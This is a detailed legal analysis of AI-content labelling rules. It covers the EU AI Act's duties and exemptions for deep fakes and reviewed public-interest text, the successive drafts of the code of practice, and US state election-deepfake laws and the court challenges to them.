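The distinction makes sense because an editor can check every claim in a text, after which it matters less who drafted it. Checking cannot make a fabricated recording real, and people often treat recordings as evidence that something happened. The deep fake rule is also easier to enforce than the text rule, since a regulator who finds an unlabelled deep fake does not need to know what happened inside the newsroom.

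A broadcaster that shows someone else's deep fake, for example in a report about a hoax, has no duty under Article 50 because it did not use the AI system that made it. Other laws or professional codes may still require it to tell viewers that the footage is fake.

The label has to reach people when they first see or hear the content. The European Commission does not accept a notice in the terms of use. A notice at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to join later, so the deployer should repeat it where possible.

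A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 goes into more detail. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, analysed the March draft, which proposed one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for human work that AI had modified. She notes that the icons do not settle how much alteration triggers the labelling duty.

### Art, satire and fiction get a lighter label

The EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose a deep fake even when it is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work, but they may do so in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 134*, adds that the disclosure should preserve the work's quality and its normal commercial use. The GDPR, by contrast, allows states to exempt art and satire from most of its rules.

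The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The audience must be able to tell what kind of work it is from its style, where it appears or what people expect there. Ambiguous content gets the ordinary label. The Commission accepts an altered picture of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies, films with younger versions of living actors, and AI music in the style of existing artists. It rejects a realistic AI influencer who tests a sponsored product, pictures with no satirical or fictional purpose that show celebrities doing things they never did, and realistic Holocaust scenes on social media.

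The ordinary label applies to works that mix information with art or humour, because their informative character prevails. This matters most for comedy programmes that report real news. The rule prevents a propaganda channel from calling a fake speech satire because the presenter made a joke at the end. It may also affect honest satirists, since good political satire usually tells the audience something about politics, but the burden on them is small because the ordinary label is only a notice.

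Film and television companies dislike even the lighter duty. Wiggin, a media law firm, compares compliance to "fitting a square peg in a round hole", arguing that the disclosure rules target deception while the industry's craft is simulating reality. The objection has some force for cinema films, where few viewers feel deceived by a digital double, but a line in the opening titles is a minor burden. The main difficulty is that the Commission leaves the form of disclosure to case-by-case judgement and doesn't say whether, for example, closing credits would be enough.

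The lighter label can also be lost when a clip is reposted. On a comedy site, the surrounding jokes make it obvious that a speech is fake, so a discreet notice is enough. If someone cuts out twenty seconds and posts them elsewhere, the new viewers see neither the jokes nor the notice. The comedian has probably done nothing wrong, because the duty extends only to the audience the comedian could foresee.

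The treatment of satirical writing is less clear. The law, as the European Commission's *Article 50* sets it out, limits the obligations "set out in this paragraph" for satirical works, and the paragraph also contains the duty to label text. But the preamble and the guidelines apply the lighter regime only to deep fakes. On that reading, an AI-written satirical column about the government would need an ordinary label if nobody had reviewed it. This will affect few satirists, since somebody normally reads their work before publication.

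Labelling an unlawful deep fake does not make it lawful. The people it depicts keep their rights over their image, voice and personal data. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's Digital Omnibus, has also banned using AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

### Which texts count as public-interest text

The second labelling duty covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission defines each part of this phrase broadly.

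A text is **published** if an indefinite and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. A paywall makes no difference. Private letters, internal company documents and messages to a small closed group are not published.

A text **informs the public** if it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Because opinions count, this includes editorials, manifestos and other writing that tries to persuade. Very short texts that communicate nothing of substance are not covered.

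Matters of **public interest** are relevant to society, whether in one village or the whole world, and deserve public debate or scrutiny. The Commission lists politics, public services, justice, policing, fundamental rights, security, health, the environment and consumer safety, plus any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. That last category is so wide that a cautious publisher will treat almost all news as covered. A football club's bankruptcy probably qualifies, though a routine match report may not.

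The duty therefore applies well beyond the press. The Commission's examples include a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media, a listed company's report to investors, and a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. Even an AI summary of a human-written article needs a label if the article is about a town council's decision.

The exemption for reviewed text is just as wide, so companies and public bodies can use it as well as newspapers.

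Some texts are outside the duty whether or not anyone has reviewed them:

- AI-written fantasy novels;
- a consultant's advice to a client;
- a company's advertisements and product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability;
- a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see.

An AI-written election leaflet probably counts as public-interest text, because it gives opinions about politics and the advertising example mentions only companies. It would then need a label unless the party had reviewed it and taken responsibility for it.

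Millions of people may ask the same chatbot about an election and receive similar answers, but none of the answers counts as published because each has only one reader. A newspaper that printed one of those answers without anyone reviewing it first would have to label it. This difference is reasonable for disclosure, since Article 50(1) already requires the chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. But neither duty covers an answer that a user copies into a personal blog.

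AI text generated before 2 August 2026 but published later needs a label. The Commission says that deep fakes the deployer made before that date don't need one, whenever they are published. A campaign that prepared fake videos in July could apparently publish them unlabelled in the autumn, though this gap will matter less as the videos become dated.

### How the text exemption entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required labels for deep fakes in images, audio and video, but not for ordinary text. In April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the draft, proposed to classify as high-risk any AI system that writes complex texts, such as news articles or novels, that readers would take for human work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical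 documentation and meet other demanding requirements.

Benifei and Tudorache made an exception for systems used only for content that undergoes human review and for which a person or company in the EU is liable or holds editorial responsibility. The current exemption closely resembles theirs.

In the position it adopted in June 2023, Parliament dropped the high-risk classification and extended the deep fake label to text, but only text in which people appear to say or do things they did not. The separate duty for public-interest text, with its exemption for reviewed text, came out of the final negotiations between Parliament and the member states, which ended in a deal in December 2023. They negotiated in private, so it is hard to establish who asked for which words.

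In 2022, review and editorial responsibility would have exempted a system's provider from a burdensome set of rules. In the final Act, similar conditions exempt a publisher from adding one line to an article. Lawmakers greatly reduced the duty but kept roughly the same conditions for exemption, so a publisher who finds them too demanding can easily add the label instead.

### Who has no labelling duty at all

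People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so neither labelling duty applies to them. The European Commission's examples of such use include a student's homework, fake pictures of one's own family and deep fakes that an individual posts on social media.

Under the AI Act, a private citizen can publish a convincing fake video of a prime minister on the eve of an election without labelling it, even if ten million people watch it. Unlike a newspaper, this person does not have to review anything or accept editorial responsibility to avoid the label. Other laws, such as defamation or election law, may still apply, and the provider of the video tool must still mark the output.

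The exclusion for personal use is reasonable in some ways, since a duty on everyone would require regulators to police jokes between friends, and most personal deep fakes reach few people. But lawmakers could have excluded only content with a small audience. Instead, they based the exclusion on the speaker's purpose, which is much harder for outsiders to determine. A party's labelling duty covers a volunteer who makes fake videos on its instructions, but an enthusiast who makes identical videos unprompted has no duty to label them.

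Companies that only host or transmit other people's content are not deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but a platform that strips the metadata from an uploaded picture does not break Article 50. A business that orders an advertisement from an agency also has no duty to label it, provided the business does not decide whether and how the agency uses AI. The agency is then the deployer and must label any deep fake.

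Deployers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output. The Commission says that posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet is enough. Foreign deployers are exempt only if the content reaches people in the EU through channels they could not foresee or control, for example because someone copies a video from a closed local service. The duty therefore legally covers almost every public website in the world, though fines will be much harder to collect from anonymous sites in uncooperative countries.

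Finally, the Act does not apply to AI systems and output that serve only scientific research. Researchers can therefore test whether volunteers notice fakes by showing them unlabelled ones.

### What the largest platforms must do about unlabelled fakes

The Digital Services Act could close part of the gap left by personal use. Under Article 35(1)(k), the measures that very large platforms and search engines can take to reduce systemic risks include prominently marking realistic fake images, audio and video, and giving users an easy tool to flag such content.

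Unlike the duties in Article 50, this one falls on the platform, so it can reach a video that a private person posted. It also applies to fakes made with any technology, including ordinary editing software. But it is weaker, because marking is only one of several measures a platform may choose. It does not mention text, so an AI-written political post by a private individual requires no visible label under either law.

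Platforms seem to label much less often than they remove. They have to send the EU a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and Sekwenz examined about 153 million statements in the category "synthetic media" from September 2023 to April 2026:

| Measure | Statements (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Removal | 129.8 million |
| Demotion, so that fewer people see the content | 19.1 million |
| Label | 1.4 million |

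Labels account for less than 1% of the total. Sekwenz cautions that the figures are counts of statements rather than separate pieces of content, and that they don't prove a platform acted because the content was synthetic. Platforms may also add many labels that they never report. The data therefore cannot show how often people see a label, but they suggest that platforms prefer removal when they intervene, which is harsher for a satirist than any notice under Article 50.

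### How large are the fines?

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. The maximum fine for EU institutions is €750,000.

Because smaller firms face the lower of the two limits, a content farm that earns €200,000 a year from advertising could be fined no more than €6,000, while a media group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. The content farm might treat its fine as a business expense. The lower limit protects small local newspapers from ruin, but it also protects the sites that readers most need a warning about. A propaganda site that sells nothing may not count as an enterprise, in which case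 the €15 million limit would presumably apply.

If a company that has signed the code of practice makes a mistake, regulators may treat its commitments as a reason to reduce the fine. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires providers to use several layers of marking and deployers to label deep fakes and certain AI-written texts. The European Union stated in the Omnibus that such codes create no legal presumption of compliance. Still, the Commission says that regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will probably ask other companies for more detailed information, so a deployer that has not signed should be ready to explain what it does instead.

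## What counts as human review of an AI-written text, and who can check it?

A deployer can publish an AI-written text on a matter of public interest without a label only under two conditions. Someone must have reviewed the text, or an editor must have exercised control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. A content farm owner who accepts liability for everything on the site therefore still has to label articles that nobody checked.

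### What a reviewer has to do

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with knowledge of the subject and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control belongs to a responsible editor, who must have and use the power to approve, change or reject the text on its substance.

The two routes suit different organisations. A compliance officer who can't stop publication can still review a report, and an editor-in-chief with no medical training can exercise control over a health article. But neither route is open to a publisher that only does one of the following:

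- corrects spelling and grammar;
- has an editorial policy;
- runs the text through an automated review;
- has an editor approve the text without engaging with its substance.

Under the third item, publishers can use an AI checker, but a person has to examine the text as well. A good checker could catch a wrong date that a tired editor misses. The requirement still seems right, because the exemption is based on the assumption that a human vouches for the text, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

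The Act does not mention fact-checking. It requires only that the content has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control". The Commission's reading is stronger than the argument a publisher might make that a general newsroom process is enough, because the content itself must have gone through the process, and an article that nobody opened has not.

The Commission doesn't say how long a review should take or how many facts the reviewer must check. The number of articles a site publishes is therefore one of the few clues an outsider has to whether they were properly reviewed. An editor who spends ten minutes on each article can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If a site with one editor publishes 300 articles a day, the editor has less than two minutes for each, which is hardly enough time to read it.

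A publisher also loses the exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. For example, if an editor approves a reporter's article about hospital closures and the website's software then adds an AI summary at the top, somebody has to check the summary too, or it needs a label. This rule matters for newsrooms that automatically shorten or rewrite articles for different readers, because the AI makes those changes after the editor has finished.

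### Who answers for the text

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or role to be easy to find. A website can put these details in its terms and conditions, but the Commission would not accept an AI label there because people often don't read them. The difference is reasonable because readers with a complaint will look for contact details, while readers who don't know that a label is missing have no reason to look for one.

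The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what an outlet publishes, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. The Commission tries to keep that law and the AI Act consistent, but it treats editorial responsibility under the AI Act as a separate concept that also covers organisations outside the media.

This condition is weak because a company can take on legal responsibility with little to lose. The Commission does not ask whether the company could pay damages or has any staff. A propaganda site could register a company with no assets and publish its address. The site would still need to review its articles, but the address would make it look like a publisher that had reviewed them.

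### Which publishers pass

The Commission's examples cover much more than newspapers:

| AI-written or AI-altered text | Who checked it | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A research centre's academic blog | Colleagues, through internal peer review | No |
| A public safety warning | A public official, before distribution | No |
| A listed company's sustainability report | Professionals in relevant posts, such as compliance | No |
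| Articles that a second AI system reviewed and edited | A human editor, for grammar only | Yes |
| A self-published book on climate change, sold online | Nobody competent | Yes |

In the three examples that pass, the reviewer works for the organisation that publishes the text. The exemption requires the reviewer to be competent but not independent, so a company can check its own account of its emissions and a political party can check its own manifesto. The Media Freedom Act's declaration is narrower in this respect, because it is open only to outlets independent of governments and parties.

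Including these organisations has some advantages. A civil protection agency warning people about a flood should not have to worry that a label will make the warning less credible, and its official probably knows more about floods than a newspaper editor. The case for including the sustainability report is weaker. The compliance department can confirm the figures, but it has no reason to object to a flattering selection of them, and fact-checking would not catch that.

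In the book example, the book should pass if its author is a climate scientist who has checked every chapter. It is unclear whether careful reading by an enthusiastic amateur is enough, because the Commission requires relevant knowledge and professional judgement. A strict interpretation of that requirement would put many bloggers outside the exemption.

The Act's exception for fighting crime lets a police force publish an unreviewed AI-written warning about a terrorist threat without a label, provided the law authorises this use of AI.

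### How the required proof shrank

An exemption that depends on what happened before publication can't be applied reliably without good evidence of what happened. The main guidance on that evidence is the voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with help from the Commission's AI Office. The experts asked for less evidence in each successive version.

The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), required publishers that relied on the exemption to keep "minimal documentation" of their reviews. This documentation had to include the date of review and approval and a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address. Publishers also had to identify who held editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they used. They could scale all these requirements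 to their size.

The reference to the approved version would have let an authority compare that version with the published page and see whether anything had changed after sign-off. Without the reference, the rule about later AI changes is very hard to enforce.

In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish and Norwegian unions of journalists objected to these records. They argued that editorial control already rests on law and press ethics, and that requiring paperwork for the exemption could lead to "indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". They also thought the records would undermine the journalism exemption in data protection law. They wanted the drafters to presume instead that certain outlets with legal responsibility for their content also exercise editorial control.

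The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) removed the date and the reference to the approved version. Bontcheva and colleagues explained in general terms that they had made elements of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. Publishers still had to keep minimal documentation showing that their texts had been reviewed, but media companies could rely on their existing processes.

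The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published on 10 June 2026, does not require signatories to document individual reviews. Media outlets already subject to editorial standards and some form of regulation or self-regulation can apply their existing procedures. Everyone else needs a review policy and a responsible person.

| What signatories must do | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
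|---|---|---|---|
| Identify who holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes, except media |
| Describe staff and procedures for review | Yes | Yes | Yes, except media |
| Publish contact details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep documents showing that reviews took place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record the approval date and final version | Yes | No | No |

Only the duty to publish contact details became stricter.

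The final code fits awkwardly with the Commission's guidelines, under which having an editorial policy does not by itself amount to review. A signatory outside the media has to produce a policy and a name, and an authority will look at those first. The policy may be the only evidence that a review took place.

### Were the journalists' unions right?

Their worry about officials is well founded. The AI Act relies on the EU's market surveillance regulation, which was written mainly for products and lets authorities demand documents and make unannounced inspections. Romania's data protection authority used an ordinary regulatory power against reporters at RISE Project, and an authority that could demand a newspaper's review records might use that power against its reporters too.

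But the approval date and web address recorded under the first draft reveal little more than the published page does, and publishers did not have to record who read the text or what they changed. Without a record of the review, an authority that doubts a publisher's word will have to ask for drafts, internal messages or interviews, which is much more intrusive than checking a record.

The records would also have been limited evidence of human review, because a date shows only that a person or a script marked the text as approved. They would have been most useful in bulk, because a file showing one editor approving 300 articles in an hour would be hard to explain. Many publishing systems already store this information automatically, so keeping it would often have cost little.

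WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and AI, instead responded to the second draft by asking for stronger compliance mechanisms, public access to compliance data and better reporting, so that researchers and civil society could oversee the rules. The draft "encouraged" signatories to give outsiders a way to flag missing labels, and WITNESS wanted to change this to "expected". The final code kept "encouraged", but signatories must still review well-supported reports and correct mistakes without undue delay.

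These proposals concern labelling in general, and WITNESS's line-by-line amendments end just before the commitment on reviewed text. Public reporting would not help much with the exemption for reviewed text, since a publisher could truthfully report that it has a policy. The proposal on flagging is more useful, because a fact-checker who finds an invented quotation in an unlabelled article would have somewhere to report it.

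The final code's main mistake is dropping the record-keeping requirement for everyone. The unions argued on behalf of outlets that have legal responsibility for their content and established press ethics. An energy company that uses a chatbot to write its sustainability report has no reporters' sources to protect, and asking when somebody approved the report would not threaten press freedom. The drafters could have kept the requirement for such companies and dropped it only for the media.

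Their reason for not doing so, that the code should not go beyond the Act, is reasonable. The Act doesn't mention records, and a demanding voluntary code might have attracted few signatories. But someone who relies on an exemption normally has to show that it applies, and that is hard to do a year after a review if nobody recorded it.

### Who can demand an explanation

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the labelling rules there and can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to think that a publisher has broken the rules may complain, whether or not the text affected them. This avoids the problem with using defamation law against unlabelled articles, where nobody has suffered enough to sue. But the Act only obliges authorities to take complaints into account, so a complainant can't insist on a decision.

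Readers will rarely have such grounds. Competitors, fact-checkers and the publisher's own staff are more likely to. A freelancer who uploads 80 articles a day knows whether anyone reads them before publication, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

The European Commission's AI Office has only a small role in labelling. It has authority when the same company makes the model, builds the AI system and deploys it, for example if an AI company used its own chatbot to write articles about public policy. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's institutions.

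Publishers that have not signed the code have to explain their own measures, and the European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code. National authorities will assess these publishers individually, according to the Commission, so one authority may accept an explanation that another rejects.

The gap analysis also limits what an authority can in practice expect from non-signatories. If the code requires no record of individual reviews, a non-signatory publisher that keeps none has no gap to explain. By dropping the record-keeping requirement for signatories, the drafters probably lowered the standard of proof for everyone.

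### Many countries were late to name an authority

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before the labelling rules began to apply. The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that did not. Euronews (2025) reported that September that Ireland was among the early countries to do so, with some 15 authorities. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Other countries may have chosen their authorities without yet appearing on the list.

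Some countries were not ready when the rules took effect. Denmark had not named a supervisor, so Danes had no national body to complain to, according to the B.T. newspaper article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (6 August 2026). A Danish site could publish unlabelled AI articles that week with little risk of enforcement by its own government.

Countries have also organised the work differently. Cyprus gave all the main roles to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided them among several bodies, according to an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In Germany, the central contact is the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Its *Single Point of Contact* page explains that it publishes the names, responsibilities and email addresses of the other authorities. This helps people who want to report an article find out which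 of the country's many regulators is responsible. The ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* provides a database of authorities across Europe for the same purpose.

An authority may not have the staff to read articles. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Regulators also have to enforce duties concerning more dangerous uses of AI, so one with a small staff may reasonably give low priority to an unlabelled article about pensions.

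### Who has signed the code

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of those signatories, 219 had signed the section for deployers, which contains the commitment on reviewed text. They include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, several advertising agencies and public bodies such as the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania.

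The news publishers on the list are mostly Lithuanian and Greek, including 15min, Delfi and Lrytas from Lithuania, and Alter Ego Media and Dimokratia.gr from Greece. No large newspaper publisher from Germany, France, Italy or Spain is on the list, but this doesn't show that they oppose the code. The Commission's guidelines already allow media companies to rely on their existing editorial processes, so an established newspaper gains little by signing.

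The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who uses the exemption. A publisher can claim it without signing anything or telling anyone, and a site that does not intend to review its articles has no reason to attract scrutiny by signing. An authority that checks only signatories would spend its time on the organisations least likely to misuse the exemption.

The Commission first used the enforcement powers it gained in August on other duties. On 1 September it sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A dispute about an unlabelled article would normally begin with a national authority, and it is still unclear how much evidence of human review the authority will demand. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines in light of national enforcement and Court of Justice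 rulings.

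## How do other countries' AI labelling rules treat news and satire?

American states have mostly left AI-written articles alone and regulated deep fakes in election campaigns instead. Their laws usually exempt news and satire, but judges have struck down some of these laws despite the exemptions. China, South Korea and India regulate AI-made content more broadly, and none exempts the press.

### The typical state law on election deep fakes

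In August 2026, 29 states had such a law in effect, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Judges had permanently barred California and Hawaii from enforcing theirs. In September, a federal judge also ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The current number is therefore 28 or 29, depending on whether one counts Montana.

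A typical US state law requires a disclaimer on realistic fake images, audio or video of a candidate during the 90 days before an election. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* shows that the details vary a lot. Texas regulates only the last 30 days. Colorado also requires metadata that names the AI tool and the time of creation. Some states punish distributors only if they intended to deceive, while others punish anyone who should have known that the content was fake. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates even with a disclaimer, and MultiState puts Oregon in the same group.

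Most of these laws exempt news organisations. A television station can usually show a deep fake in a news programme if it tells viewers that the material may not be authentic. Stations are often not liable for paid campaign advertisements either, partly because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own advertisements. Newspapers and news sites have similar protection, typically only if they say the material is fake. Satire is not covered, either because the law expressly exempts it or because the law applies only to fakes that a reasonable person would take for real.

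The news exemptions mainly protect people who pass on someone else's deep fake. A newspaper that cloned a candidate's voice for its own podcast would probably need a disclaimer, much as it would in the EU.

### A parody of Kamala Harris

The main court case about these laws began with a parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, minutes later, according to their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

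The two statutes treated satire in opposite ways. AB 2839 banned people from distributing election material that contained realistic fake audio, images or video of a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards, and only to people who acted knowingly and with malice, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received the material could sue a distributor for damages, even one who had only reposted it.

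Under AB 2839, satirists could publish a deep fake if they added a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The notice had to be at least as large as any other text in the video, so on many videos it would have filled the screen. Kohls's lawyers say that an earlier version of the bill exempted satire, and that legislators, in coordination with Newsom's office, replaced the exemption with the notice requirement.

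AB 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million users in California. Platforms had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the content within 72 hours if it met the statute's definition. Removal was compulsory in the 120 days before an election. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could sue if they disagreed with a platform's decision.

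AB 2655 required no notice on satire but did not define the term. It exempted online newspapers and broadcasters only if they disclosed that the deceptive content did not show anything real.

### Why both statutes fell in 2025

Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, because removing and labelling users' posts is what publishers do. He did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects, so the law will have little effect unless the state wins on appeal.

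In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the constitutionality of AB 2839. Because the statute restricted political speech based on its content, California had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. California's evidence included robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he found that the statute restricted far more than it needed to. It penalised fakes that were merely likely to do harm, and let people sue even if they had suffered no harm. It also applied only to fakes that hurt a candidate or undermined confidence in the result, so a fake that flattered a candidate was legal.

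The notice for satire did not save the statute either. Mendez thought a compulsory notice on a parody "would kill the joke". California argued that the statute's definition covered only content that seemed authentic and so excluded parody. Mendez answered that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was covered, which helped persuade Mendez that the statute was also too vague.

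His reasoning is convincing for the notice California prescribed, which would fill the screen and ruin the video, but less so for a discreet notice of the kind the EU accepts for evident satire. Kohls had labelled his own video a parody and presumably did not think the label ruined it. But American law treats compelled labels differently, because judges presume that speakers know best how to present their own message.

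The weakest part of the ruling is Mendez's confidence in the alternatives. He relied on an expert who described X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok as workable ways to flag falsehoods. California's expert replied that fakes spread too quickly for officials to counter and tend to stay in people's minds. A correction might well work for a fake that appears in August, but there is almost no time to correct one released the night before the vote. Mendez required the state to prove that the alternatives would fail, and the state had not tried them.

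His order protects only the plaintiffs: the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, Kohls and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Anyone else accused under AB 2839 would have to argue the point again, though they would have a strong precedent.

### The appeal over AB 2655

California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the briefs that followed concern AB 2655. The state argues that the statute does not treat platforms as publishers, because it gives them no choice about what to remove and only requires them to follow the law. X Corp. replies in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that taking away a platform's choice is exactly what Section 230 forbids. X's argument seems stronger, since almost any state law could escape Section 230 if a duty to obey it were enough.

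X also objects that a platform could be sued for removing too little but never for removing too much. Its example is a five-second clip posted by Harris's campaign, in which JD Vance appears to concede that Republicans are anti-union. The clip stops just before he says that this isn't true of him or Donald Trump. A reviewer would have three days to decide whether a real recording, cut short, counts as a deep fake. X has an interest in avoiding the cost of such reviews, but the statute would have given a satirist or newspaper no remedy if X had wrongly removed their post.

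The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which gives journalists free legal help, also sided with the platforms. It told the appeal court that the exemption for newspapers and broadcasters was inadequate because it required them to say that a video was fake, which experts can take weeks to establish. The exemption also did not protect a news story about a deep fake once somebody had shared it on social media. A candidate who disliked the story could report it, and the platform might delete it to be safe.

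California's news exemption asked journalists to certify a fact that they might still be investigating. This is a better criticism of the exemption than the general complaint about editorial freedom. The EU avoids the problem because journalists there have no labelling duty when they only report on someone else's deep fake.

Axios still listed California's law as permanently blocked in August 2026. WashU Law's *Political Media* describes a third California statute from 2024, AB 2355, which Kohls didn't challenge and which requires political committees to put a standard AI disclaimer on their advertisements. This requirement is much closer to ordinary campaign finance disclosure, but the Montana ruling suggests that even such laws are at risk, because it too concerned undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*).

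### Minnesota's law has survived so far

Minnesota's 2023 law is harsher than either California statute. Within 90 days of an election, it is a crime to share a deep fake of a candidate without consent if the person knows it is a deep fake and intends to injure the candidate or influence the result. Labelling the deep fake is not a defence. Satire falls outside the law only to the extent that a reasonable person would not believe it.

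Kohls sued again in September 2024, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The trial judge refused to suspend the law. She held that Kohls had no standing to challenge it, because nobody would reasonably mistake a video labelled as parody for a real one. Her reasoning is hard to reconcile with the California case, where evidence that people had been fooled helped him win.

The federal appeal court for the region upheld the refusal in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judges found Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for urgent relief. Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025) reports that a judge in X's separate case rejected its Section 230 claim in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it. The judge did not decide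 X's First Amendment claim.

Minnesota's law has survived because of challengers' delay and lack of standing, and no judge in these cases has held it constitutional. Its ban is broader than California's in some respects, so it would probably be hard to defend if a court applied Mendez's reasoning. Meanwhile, people who post political videos in Minnesota risk prosecution.

### Why exemptions cut both ways in American law

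A state deep fake law with no exemptions restricts parody and news reporting, which the First Amendment protects, but a state that adds exemptions has to explain why it trusts some speakers more than others.

AB 2839 illustrates the second problem. Candidates could publish deep fakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air deceptive content, if they included a disclaimer. Broadcasters and websites could not be made to pay damages. Mendez treated these rules as discrimination between speakers and counted them against the statute. California suggested saving the satire provision by deleting only the rule on the size of the notice, but Mendez said this would leave a law requiring labels on jokes and not on more harmful fakes meant to deceive.

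The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010. Congress had restricted election spending by companies but exempted media companies, and the majority took the exemption as a sign that Congress did not believe its own reason for the restriction. If corporate money distorts elections, a newspaper company's money should too. By the same reasoning, a fake video that misleads voters also misleads them when it is shown on television.

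Some press exemptions may still be constitutional, because the Supreme Court has also said that a law may treat speakers differently for reasons other than a preference for what they say. Exempting stations from liability for candidates' advertisements that they are not allowed to refuse would easily survive a constitutional challenge. An exemption for "bona fide" news is harder to defend, because an official or judge must decide which news is bona fide.

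Mendez suggested that California could penalise false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow only candidates who had actually been harmed to sue. Laws that narrow would hardly need an exemption for satire, because satire rarely misstates voting details, but they would also miss most deceptive deep fakes.

### Putting the duty on the AI company

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, avoids the problem in another way. It applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed hidden information in the output, including the company's name, the system and the time of creation, and provide a free tool that detects this information. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

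The AI company has to add the mark before anyone knows whether the picture will be used in a newspaper, a satire or a scam, so nobody has to decide who is a journalist. Satirists don't have to disclose anything, and the hidden mark doesn't interfere with the joke. The Act exempts services that offer only their own films, television programmes or games, but that exemption is based on the type of product.

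The drawback is that a voter who watches a fake video sees no label unless the person who posted it added one or a platform displays the hidden information, which large platforms don't have to do until 2027. The Act doesn't cover text. It also leaves out generators with fewer users, and someone planning a deceptive campaign can easily choose one of those.

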